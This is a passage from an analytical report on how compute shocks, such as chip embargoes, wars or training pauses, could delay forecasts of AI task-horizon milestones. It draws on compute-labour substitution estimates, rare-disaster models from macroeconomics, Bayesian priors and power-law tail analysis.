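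These delays would be longer if returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests they might. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fitted the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and projected a delay of 7 years instead of 2 for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

This model's equation for algorithmic progress has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without more chips. Their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins.

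Accounting for growth in the number of human researchers changes the result very little. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff. If they made the labour supply grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same equation would give a reduction of 28%, or somewhat more if slower chip growth also limited the number of AI researchers.

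That equation assumes a moderate degree of substitution between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. More labour can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. In that case, a software-only explosion would require proportional improvements in algorithms to get easier to find as algorithms get better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

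Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

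Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second estimate is meant to measure how companies trade such experiments against labour. Three months later, in one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training took only a tenth of all research and development compute, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test.

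A made-up example shows when the disagreement matters for a shock. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, gives compute and labour equal weight, and starts with one unit of each. The table shows how much research effort falls in three situations:

| Shock | σ near 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the research chips lost, labour unaffected | 50% | 29% | 27% |
| The same loss after labour has grown a hundredfold | 50% | 29% | 3% |
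| Half of all chips lost when AI does all the research | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the same for every σ because AI researchers also run on chips. Losing half of all chips halves both experiments and labour, so substituting one for the other can't help. Easy substitution gives much protection only when a shock spares the chips that run the AI researchers.

The elasticity, σ, matters much more during an interruption. Suppose an export ban stops a company from buying new chips but its existing chips keep running. If σ is 2.58 and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly, better algorithms produce more AI labour, which improves the algorithms further, and the ban might barely slow progress. If σ is near 0, the extra labour soon becomes useless, and progress slows to the rate that a fixed supply of experiments allows.

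Recent evidence from Anthropic makes the compute-only model harder to defend. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that the company is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration, research labour already matters in a way that an equation with only experimental compute leaves out. The evidence does not show that AI labour could keep accelerating research if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute has been growing as well.

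### Newer time horizons and the 2029 and 2033 dates

The dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are outdated because they rely on time horizons doubling every 7 months, and measurements since 2025 show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of compute spending.

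That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

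A working week is about 40 hours and a working month about 167, so one-month tasks are only two doublings away. At the recent pace, AI would complete them with 50% reliability around mid-2027. Even if the doubling time went back to 7 months, AI would reach that point in early 2028. In OpenAI's 2025 projection, compute growth slows only from about 2028, too late to cause anything like the four-year delay in the original forecast. A sudden shock could still cause a delay. If growth fell to half speed now, the remaining 7 months would become about 15.

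The 80% milestone is more exposed to a compute slowdown. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model in late May 2026. Reaching one-month tasks would take almost six more doublings, which would happen in early 2028 at the recent pace or late 2029 at the old one. A compute slowdown that began in 2028 could therefore delay this milestone, particularly if growth had already slowed for other reasons.

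The faster pace also weakens the argument for proportionality. Whitfill and colleagues derived it from two constant growth rates, but time horizons have not grown at a constant rate since 2024. Unless compute growth has roughly doubled too, something else has changed the relationship. Reinforcement learning and AI help with research are plausible causes. Forecasters using the model now should re-estimate the ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth from recent data and be less confident that it will stay fixed when compute growth slows.

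Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR says on the page for its earlier task suite that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but AI did worse on those that required judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

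We convert an error in a time horizon into months by dividing the logarithm of the error factor by the growth rate, as we do for a loss of stock. At the recent pace, Cotra's confidence interval spans about 13 months of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 4 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

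The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work could be larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the recent pace, time horizons take about a year and a half to grow that much, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. Internal work is messier than METR's tasks, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the internal figures matter more for forecasting the automation of real research.

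It is also unclear how long a time horizon full coding automation requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier in the year, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At the recent pace of time horizon growth, that change alone makes the forecast date nearly 6 months earlier, a shift about twice as large as the delay from losing 30% of effective compute in the illustrative forecast. A shock would have to destroy most of the stock or stop growth for a year or more to stand out against uncertainty of this size.

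## Setting the frequency and recovery of shocks with rare-disaster models

AI progress has not halted for a year or more since deep learning took off in the early 2010s, so AI's history provides little evidence of how often such halts happen. Macroeconomists have a similar problem, because a typical country has only one or two economic disasters in a century. They therefore fit models to data pooled from many countries to estimate how often disasters begin, how long they last and how much of the loss a country later recovers.

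### The Rietz–Barro model

Rare-disaster models began with a puzzle in finance. Over the long run, stocks have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills, a gap called the equity premium. In 1985, the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that ordinary ups and downs in consumption are far too small to explain it. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertain consumption, and economists usually assume a value between 2 and 5. At a value of 4, the standard model predicts a premium of about 0.16 points. Matching the real premium would take a value of 175.

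Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that stockholders want compensation for a small chance of something like the Great Depression. Many economists thought his disasters were unrealistically large and frequent. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked them against history. His version of the model has one equation for output:

log output next year = log output this year + g + u + v

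Here g is trend growth, u is ordinary noise drawn from a bell curve, and v is the disaster term. In most years v is zero. A disaster happens with probability 1 − e^(−p), where p is the hazard rate. When it does, v equals ln(1 − b), where b is the share of output lost. To simulate a path, a modeller adds the trend and the noise each year, checks whether a disaster happens and, if it does, draws b from the sizes of past disasters. Every disaster in this model is a level shock, with no later recovery.

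To estimate p and b, Barro listed every fall of 15% or more in GDP per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century. He left out five that followed wars, when governments cut their spending but consumers mostly did not. That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, or 1.7% a year, and he considered 1.5–2% reasonable. The falls ranged from 15% to 64%, with a mean of 29%, and ten were 45% or more. (Barro and Tao Jin later fitted a power law to disaster sizes, a method that belongs with extreme value theory.)

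Barro counted each disaster once, however many years it lasted. A six-year war is one event, and b is the total loss from peak to trough. A shock model for AI should follow the same rule. If a modeller counts every year of a long chip embargo as a separate event and also gives each event the full length of the embargo, the modelled delay will be far too long.

The sizes of the disasters are harder to carry over to effective compute. Barro's mean fall of 29% lowers log output by 0.34, which is about 14 years of growth in an economy that grows 2.5% a year. In the illustrative forecast, effective compute grows that much in 3 months. Barro also measured the falls against the trend that output would otherwise have followed, which raised the mean from 29% to 35%. The same adjustment would be much larger for effective compute, which would be 75% below trend after one year without growth, even if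 no chips were lost.

### Slow disasters and partial recoveries

Real disasters take years, and countries often regain part of what they lose. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) models both facts using consumer spending in 24 countries. The model splits log consumption into a potential level, a temporary gap below it and noise. Each year, a country has some chance of entering a disaster or, if it is already in one, of leaving it. Each disaster year brings two random shocks. One temporarily lowers consumption, by 11% on average, and the other permanently changes potential consumption, by −2.5% on average. The gap shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, so consumption drifts back towards its new potential.

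In the revised 2012 estimates, the average disaster reaches its trough after about 6 years, with consumption down roughly 30%. Consumption later recovers about half of that fall. A country has a 2.8% chance of entering a disaster each year and, once in one, an 83.5% chance of still being in it the next year. The median disaster therefore lasts 4 years, but about one in six lasts more than 10.

Recovery varies just as much. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by only about 7%, while the long crisis of the 1940s and 1950s lowered South Korea's by 48%. In their model, a disaster can also leave a country better off in the long run, for example by forcing it to reform its institutions.

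A modeller can apply these findings to AI by copying either the percentage fall or the years of lost growth, and the two methods give very different delays. The table below shows shocks that begin two years into the median run of the illustrative forecast, which would reach the milestone after four years without a shock. "Half recovered" means that half of the lost ground eventually comes back. The part still to be recovered shrinks by 37% a year, a rate estimated from national data.

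| Shock | No recovery | Half recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of effective compute lost at once | 3 months | 2 months |
| Growth stops for 2 years | 24 months | 18 months |
| Growth stops for 6 years | 72 months | 59 months |

The length of the halt matters far more than the size of the loss. Recovery from a two-year halt saves 6 months, which is twice the entire delay from losing 30% of effective compute. It would save 12 months if the milestone were far enough away for the recovery to finish first. A late recovery has little effect on the forecast arrival date, because the milestone may come before most of the lost ground is regained.

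Whether AI would catch up depends on what stopped it. If a treaty halts large training runs while chip factories keep working, companies can use the accumulated chips when the treaty ends, and researchers may have found better algorithms in the meantime. If a war destroys the factories, those chips are never made, and normal growth may not return until the factories are rebuilt. Catching up also has physical limits. The half-recovery from a two-year halt requires effective compute to grow almost sevenfold in the first year afterwards, which is conceivable with a stockpile of chips. After a six-year halt, it would have to grow more than eighteenfold, so 72 months is probably a better estimate than 59.

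### When the hazard rate changes

A constant hazard rate treats 1913 and 1955 as equally dangerous. Economists dropped this assumption mainly because stock prices swing widely even in decades without disasters, which a constant risk can't explain. Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, let the hazard rate h move randomly:

dh = κ(h̄ − h)dt + σ√h dB

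The first term pulls h back towards its average, h̄, at a speed set by κ. The second adds random movement, where dB is a small random step. The square root makes the rate move more when it is already high, so it stays low most of the time and occasionally spikes. Wachter set the average at 3.55% a year.

*Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix) instead varies severity, so the amount an asset would lose in a disaster changes over time. *Disaster Risk and Business Cycles* (Gourio, 2012) uses a business-cycle model to show that a rise in disaster risk also lowers investment, employment and output. By analogy, a growing threat of war over Taiwan could slow the building of data centres before any war began, though it might also persuade governments to pay for new chip factories elsewhere. A model that includes only the effects of events that occur leaves out both of these responses.

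To see what a changing hazard rate does to a forecast, suppose the long-run rate is 3.3% a year but current tensions have raised it to 10%, and that the excess shrinks with κ at 0.5, halving about every 17 months. Ignoring any further random movement, the chance of at least one shock before the milestone is:

| Run | Constant 3.3% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 5% | 12% |
| 4 years | 12% | 22% |
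| 10 years | 28% | 37% |

The current tension more than doubles the risk for the fast run but raises it by only about a third for the slow one. A forecaster who cares about the early tail therefore needs today's hazard rate, which a long historical average estimates poorly.

Today's disaster rate is very hard to measure. *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* (Huang, Jin and Zhou, 2025) estimates disaster risk from national accounts for 42 countries going back to 1833, without using asset prices. In quiet times, the hazard rate settles at about 1.8% a year. The probability of a world disaster rises above 50% in 1914–16, 1931 and 1940–44. For the United States, the country-level probability reaches only about 4% after the 2008 financial crisis, while an earlier estimate from option prices peaked at 42%. Huang and colleagues think the option prices also reflected financial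 risks that had little to do with consumption. Inferring the chance of a chip war from chip companies' share prices would be difficult for the same reason, since those prices also reflect everything else that worries investors.

### Estimating a rate from few events or none

National disasters are only a rough guide to interruptions in AI, so we can also estimate the hazard rate from AI's own short record. If growth in effective compute has had no interruption in 15 years, dividing zero events by 15 years gives a hazard rate of zero, which is not credible. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate chosen before seeing the data.

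For events that follow a Poisson process, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. (This b has nothing to do with the size of a disaster.) They work like earlier data, as if someone had already seen a events in b years. After n events in T years of real observation, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with parameters a + n and b + T. Its mean is:

(a + n)/(b + T)

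Averaging e^(−ht), the chance of no event in the next t years, over the updated distribution and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one event:

1 − [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^(a + n)

The Jeffreys prior is a standard default for when there is little other information, and for a Poisson rate it sets a to 1/2 and b to 0. With no events in 15 years, the mean rate is 0.5/15, or 3.3% a year, and the chance of at least one interruption in the next 4 years is:

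1 − (15/19)^0.5 ≈ 11%

Treating 3.3% as the known rate would give 12.5%. The Bayesian figure is lower because much of the distribution lies close to zero and the mean depends on a small chance of a high rate. The 90% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 13% a year, so the record mostly rules out very frequent interruptions.

The estimate is sensitive to whether the chip shortage of 2020–22 counts as an interruption. Counting it raises a + n from 0.5 to 1.5, which triples the mean rate to 10% a year and raises the chance of an interruption within four years from 11% to 30%. Whether it should count depends on how an interruption is defined. Car makers had to stop production lines, but the illustrative forecast is about effective compute, and a shortage that barely slowed the growth of effective compute is not an interruption in that sense.

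Counting mild events also lowers the average severity of the shocks. In Barro's data, adding the 21 falls of 10–14% to his 60 disasters would raise the rate from 1.7% to 2.3% a year and lower the average fall from 29% to about 25%. A modeller who counts the chip shortage but simulates every event as a two-year halt would expect a delay of 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 months over four years. It is better to estimate the two kinds of event separately. If a shortage causes a 3-month delay and comes at 10% a year, and a two-year halt comes at 3.3% a year, the expected delay over four years is 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4 months.

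The choice of prior also matters, especially when there are few events, as Kerman points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*. He proposes setting a to 1/3. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend a formula equivalent to setting a to 1. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), and Sevilla and Erdil wanted to remove its dependence on what counts as a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next decade if a trial is a decade, and 48% if it is a year. Their version gives 50% whatever the unit.

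Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, as with a war or a worldwide ban on training. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a similar problem with Laplace's original rule, which gives an event a 50% chance of occurring in the first period, and recommends using comparable events to choose a lower starting probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which covers events that are possible but have never been observed, also argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that the prior should include all the available information.

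National disasters can supply that information. A prior with a = 1 and b = 36 has a mean of 2.8% a year, which matches the estimate by Nakamura and colleagues, and carries the weight of one event in 36 years. The table compares it with the other priors after 15 years of observation:

| Prior | Mean rate, no events | Chance in 4 years | Mean rate, one event | Chance in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
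| Kerman, a = 1/3 | 2.2% | 8% | 8.9% | 27% |
| Jeffreys, a = 1/2 | 3.3% | 11% | 10% | 30% |
| Sevilla and Erdil, a = 1 | 6.7% | 21% | 13.3% | 38% |
| National disasters, a = 1, b = 36 | 2.0% | 7% | 3.9% | 14% |

With the national prior, one event doubles the estimated rate instead of tripling or quadrupling it. This smaller change is useful only if national disasters are a fair comparison, and giving the prior a weight of 36 years is a judgement. A modeller who doubts the comparison should reduce a and b in proportion, which keeps the prior mean at 2.8% but gives AI's own record more weight.

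When the illustrative forecast uses the Jeffreys estimate with no past events, and every event stops growth for two years before normal growth resumes, the 10th percentile moves later by about 10 days, the median by nearly 3 months and the 90th percentile by nearly 10 months. If every event instead destroys 30% of effective compute, the median moves later by less than two weeks and the 90th percentile by about a month.

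### The dispute over whether disasters explain stock returns

In *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Ghosh and Julliard (2012) concluded that they probably cannot. They used a method that lets the probability of each kind of year differ from its frequency in the data. This allows for a possible defence of Barro's theory, that the countries with good data were lucky and had fewer disasters than they should have expected. The standard model still needed very high risk aversion to explain the premium. They also found that recorded disasters could explain the premium only if one came every 6 to 10 years, whereas the usual calibration has one every 59. They argued that earlier studies had found otherwise because those studies treated a fall spread over several years as if it had happened in one.

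Nakamura and colleagues agree that this shortcut matters. In their model, making disasters instant and permanent raises the predicted premium from 4.8% to 47%. They argue that slow disasters with partial recovery can still explain the premium if risk aversion is 6.4 and people are fairly willing to shift consumption between years, which they treat separately from risk aversion. They also distrust tests that depend on matching stock returns to consumption year by year, because markets closed and governments controlled prices during wars. *The Dynamics of Crises and the Equity Premium* (Branger, Kraft and Meinerding, 2014) offers a different reply. In its model, consumption falls by only 3–7% at a time, but a fall can tip the economy into a bad state in which further falls are more likely. The model fits the length of real crises and still produces a large premium.

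Most of this dispute is about investors' preferences, which an AI forecast doesn't need. A modeller can use the record of disasters without accepting that they explain stock returns. The objection to treating a long disaster as a single moment still applies, but while this shortcut exaggerates the danger in finance, it leaves out most of the delay in an AI forecast. If effective compute ended six years of disruption 30% below where it began, the milestone would arrive more than six years late. Applying the 30% loss all at once would give a delay of only 3 months.

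### How much the national record can support

Of Barro's 60 disasters, 47 belong to the two world wars or the Great Depression, so the record contains far fewer than 60 independent events. Treating all 60 as independent and using a Jeffreys prior gives a 90% interval of 1.4% to 2.1% a year for the chance that a country enters a disaster. Barro alternatively counts three global shocks in a century, or 3% a year. With the same prior, the 90% interval for that rate is 1% to 7%, which better reflects the uncertainty left by a single century of data.

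For AI, the global count is probably more relevant, because chip production depends on several countries at once. Nakamura and colleagues put the chance of a world disaster at 3.7% a year. When one occurs, a given country has a 62% chance of being affected. Each country also has a 0.6% chance a year of entering a disaster on its own. If a supply chain needs three countries, and a world disaster reaches each of them independently, the chance that at least one enters a disaster is about 5.2% a year, versus 2.8% for a single country.

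The data are also weakest for the worst disasters. Barro had no figures for Indonesia in 1942–48 or Malaysia in 1941–45. Nakamura and colleagues rejected the GDP series he used because it sometimes filled wartime gaps by interpolation, and they included only countries with unbroken annual figures from before the First World War. This makes their data more reliable but excludes countries where disaster was bad enough to interrupt record-keeping, so the estimates may understate the worst outcomes.

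Even with similar data, estimates of how often disasters start and how long they last depend on the model. An early version of the estimates by Nakamura and colleagues, summarised for CEPR, a network of economists, had a disaster rate of 1.7% a year and an average length of 6.5 years, while the revised version has 2.8% and about 6 years. In the model by Huang and colleagues, disasters are more frequent and usually milder, and last only about 2 years. The share of time that a country spends in disaster varies less, at roughly 10%, 15% and 12% respectively. A modeller can therefore be more confident about the average amount of disruption than about how it divides into events. That division still affects the late tail of the forecast, because a few six-year halts produce much later dates than many two-year ones.

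More fundamentally, consumption and GDP are poor proxies for the inputs to AI. The US economy was strong during the Second World War. GDP per person then fell by 28% between 1944 and 1947 as military spending ended, but consumer spending did not fall. Nakamura and colleagues note that consumption may fall in a disaster partly because government spending crowds it out. In a future war, some of that spending could go to data centres, so a consumption disaster might even speed up AI. A blockade that stopped exports of advanced chips could instead halt the growth of compute long before consumption fell by 10%. A pause agreed by governments might not affect consumption at all.

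Recovery is uncertain for the same reason. Huang and colleagues find that countries recover 55.5% of their losses on average, and that 31% of disasters end with consumption above its old trend. Nobody knows whether AI would recover more or less than that. The national record is most useful for estimating how often wars and depressions happen. Forecasters have to estimate the length of an AI interruption from evidence about chip factories, export controls and treaties, and a deliberate pause needs its own hazard rate.

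## Sizing rare shocks with power laws and extreme value theory

The late tail of a forecast depends most on the largest shocks, for which there is the least data. Only ten of Barro's 60 disasters cut a country's output by 45% or more. A modeller who draws severities from past events can also never simulate a shock worse than the worst on record. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large observations, replaces the sparse end of the record with a fitted curve. The shape of that curve determines whether the average delay is finite.

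### Power laws and infinite averages

A quantity follows a power law above some minimum x₀ if its chance of exceeding x is:

(x₀/x)^α

The tail exponent, α, measures how quickly large values become rare. If α is 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as likely, however large the first event was. A smaller α means a heavier tail. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential or the bell curve, each doubling in size cuts the chance by a larger factor than the last.

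The mean of a power law is finite only if α is above 1, and its variance only if α is above 2. When α = 1, for example, events between 10 and 100 are a tenth as likely as events between 1 and 10 but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Every later tenfold range adds that amount too, so the mean is infinite.

Any sample has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) shows that this average keeps growing as data accumulate when α is below 1, and fluctuates wildly around a finite value when α is between 1 and 2. The same happens in a Monte Carlo simulation, so a modeller who runs ten times as many paths may find that the mean delay has gone up.

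### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so statisticians usually fit only the tail. The standard method, peaks over threshold, has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold and keep only the events above it.
2. Subtract the threshold from each event to get its excess, w, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution. In this distribution the chance of an excess greater than w is (1 + ξw/c)^(−1/ξ), where c sets the scale.
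3. Read off the shape parameter, ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that severity has an upper limit.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds. If the fit is good, c changes but ξ stays about the same.

The method works because, for a wide class of distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approach this family of curves, so the modeller doesn't need to know how ordinary events behave. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* points out that working with excesses uses more of the data than an older method, which keeps only the largest event in each year or decade.

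The threshold must be high enough to keep ordinary events from distorting the fit, but low enough to leave sufficient data. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) shows what happens when it is too low. The paper fits power laws to z = 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal to disaster consumption, which has no upper limit as the loss b approaches 100%. A single power law fitted to 99 falls in consumption of about 10% or more gave an exponent α of 6.27. Raising the threshold to 14.5% lowered α to about 5.5, and the curve predicted too few large disasters. Barro and Jin then fitted separate exponents for smaller and larger disasters and estimated the dividing line from the data. The exponent for larger disasters was 4.16, and moving the threshold changed it only to 4.05.

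### What the records of disasters, wars and epidemics support

The dividing line fell at a loss of 27.5%, so the upper exponent was estimated from only 22 disasters. Its 95% interval runs from 2.66 to 6.14. An earlier draft of *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* had put the exponent near 5. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats countries hit by the same world war as independent observations. Gaps in the data on the worst disasters also add some bias, although Barro and Jin argue that they distort a fitted exponent less than they distort a simple average.

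Pueyo (2013), in *Is it a power law distribution?*, disputes their choice of variable. He measured 691 contractions of GDP in 39 countries and found that b itself follows a power law for losses between about 5% and 50%, with a tail exponent of 0.77. For losses up to 32%, this fits far better than a power law in 1/(1 − b). Above 32% there are only 30 events, too few to tell which fits better. The dispute matters little for the illustrative forecast, since a 32% loss of effective compute delays it by only about 3 months. The delays that matter come from larger losses, for which neither side has enough data.

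Deaths in war have a much heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and fits a power law to the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The reported exponent is 1.53, which is the tail exponent plus 1, so the comparable figure is 0.53. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years and counts civilians as well as soldiers. For the 331 conflicts above a threshold of 25,000 casualties, it finds ξ = 1.5, or a tail exponent of 0.67. Both exponents imply an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. When Cirillo and Taleb included that limit, the mean for conflicts equivalent to at least 145,000 casualties in today's population was 37 million casualties, about twice the average of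 the recorded conflicts.

Tails this heavy also make it hard to tell whether the world has become safer. Wars with more than about 27,000 battle deaths began every 6 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. When Clauset simulated a world in which the risk of war never changed, 62% of the histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. Some scholars see this "long peace" as a real change, but Clauset calculated that it would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing.

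The evidence for a power law is weaker for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found that deaths in major epidemics over 2,500 years appear to have an infinite mean. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found no evidence favouring a power law. Data simulated from a lognormal distribution cut off at the lower end, which has a finite mean, looked just like the real data.

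In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) instead measured intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918–20 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, and that the yearly probability could as much as triple in coming decades. In a conference abstract, they extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and got an average interval of less than 12,000 years. No epidemic in their four centuries of data came close to killing that many people, so the figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

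None of these exponents for deaths can be used to model how long an interruption to AI would last. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) finds that wars become very deadly mainly because the fighting escalates, and that a war's length explains only 15% of the variation in the logarithm of its death toll. A modeller needs data on how long interruptions last, or on the share of compute lost.

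### Which shocks give heavy-tailed delays

A heavy-tailed loss does not always cause a heavy-tailed delay. Suppose a shock destroys a share b of effective compute and z = 1/(1 − b) follows a power law with exponent α above some minimum z₀. Under exponential growth the delay is −ln(1 − b)/g, which equals ln(z)/g. The chance that it exceeds d years is therefore the chance that z exceeds e^(gd):

(z₀/e^(gd))^α = z₀^α × e^(−αgd)

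This is an exponential distribution, so the delay has a thin tail. Taking the logarithm of a power law always has this effect. Each further tenfold reduction in the compute left after a loss adds the same amount of time to regrowth, but makes the loss 10^α times less likely.

Under hyperbolic growth, with R years left before the formula breaks down, the delay is R(z^φ − 1). Here φ measures the strength of the acceleration. For the delay to exceed d, z must exceed (1 + d/R)^(1/φ), which has the probability:

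z₀^α × (1 + d/R)^(−α/φ)

For large d, this is a power law with exponent α/φ. The tail is heavier when growth accelerates more strongly, because the loss returns the process to an earlier level, where it grew much more slowly.

The table applies Barro and Jin's upper exponent of 4.16 to shocks that destroy at least 27.5% of the compute stock. The hyperbolic path has φ = 0.5 and R = 4 years.

| Share of these shocks that are worse | Loss | Delay, exponential, fourfold a year | Delay, hyperbolic |
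|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 58% | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 100 | 76% | 12 months | 4.2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 17 months | 6.8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | 22 months | 10.2 years |

On the exponential path, each row adds about 5 months. On the hyperbolic path, the steps grow from 2 years to more than 3. The hyperbolic tail still falls off fairly quickly, with an exponent of 8.3. In Ord's equation for research done entirely by AI, φ equals λ − β and cannot exceed 1 unless ideas get easier to find. If φ is at most 1 and α is near 4, the delay has a finite mean and variance. Uncertainty about α matters more in practice. Across Barro and Jin's 95% interval, the 1-in-100 delay on the exponential path ranges from 9 to 18 months.

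Under exponential growth, the delay has a thin tail only if near-total losses are rare enough. To remove the upper limit on deaths in wars, Cirillo and Taleb transformed each toll in the same way as −ln(1 − b), where b is the share of the world's population killed, and fitted a power law to the result. If losses of compute followed the same pattern, near-total losses would be common enough to give the delay an infinite mean even under exponential growth. But no war in their data killed more than 19% of humanity, so the data can't show how the probability falls between 19% and 100%. For compute, a modeller has to judge directly how likely a 99% loss is compared with a 90% loss. The 99% loss may well be much less likely, because algorithms survive in many copies and chips are spread over many sites.

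Interruptions are simpler because the delay is proportional to their length. The delay therefore has the same tail exponent on both kinds of path, as long as growth recovers before the milestone.

Suppose interruptions stop growth completely and last at least 6 months, with a mean of 18 months. If their lengths follow a power law, α is 1.5, and about 1 interruption in 90 lasts more than ten years. If the time beyond the first 6 months is exponential, only about 1 in 13,000 lasts that long. But 22% of interruptions last more than two years under the exponential, compared with 12.5% under the power law, so a modeller with a record of only short interruptions could easily misjudge how common long ones are.

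With a power law, a very long total delay usually comes from one event. A run with two such interruptions has a 2.2% chance that at least one lasts more than ten years, and a 0.1% chance that both last more than five. For large x, the chance that all interruptions together exceed x years is roughly the expected number of interruptions times the chance that a single one exceeds x. In the illustrative forecast, the smooth model gives about a 3-in-a-million chance that the milestone takes more than a century. Adding these power-law interruptions at 5% a year raises that chance to about 1 in 10,000.

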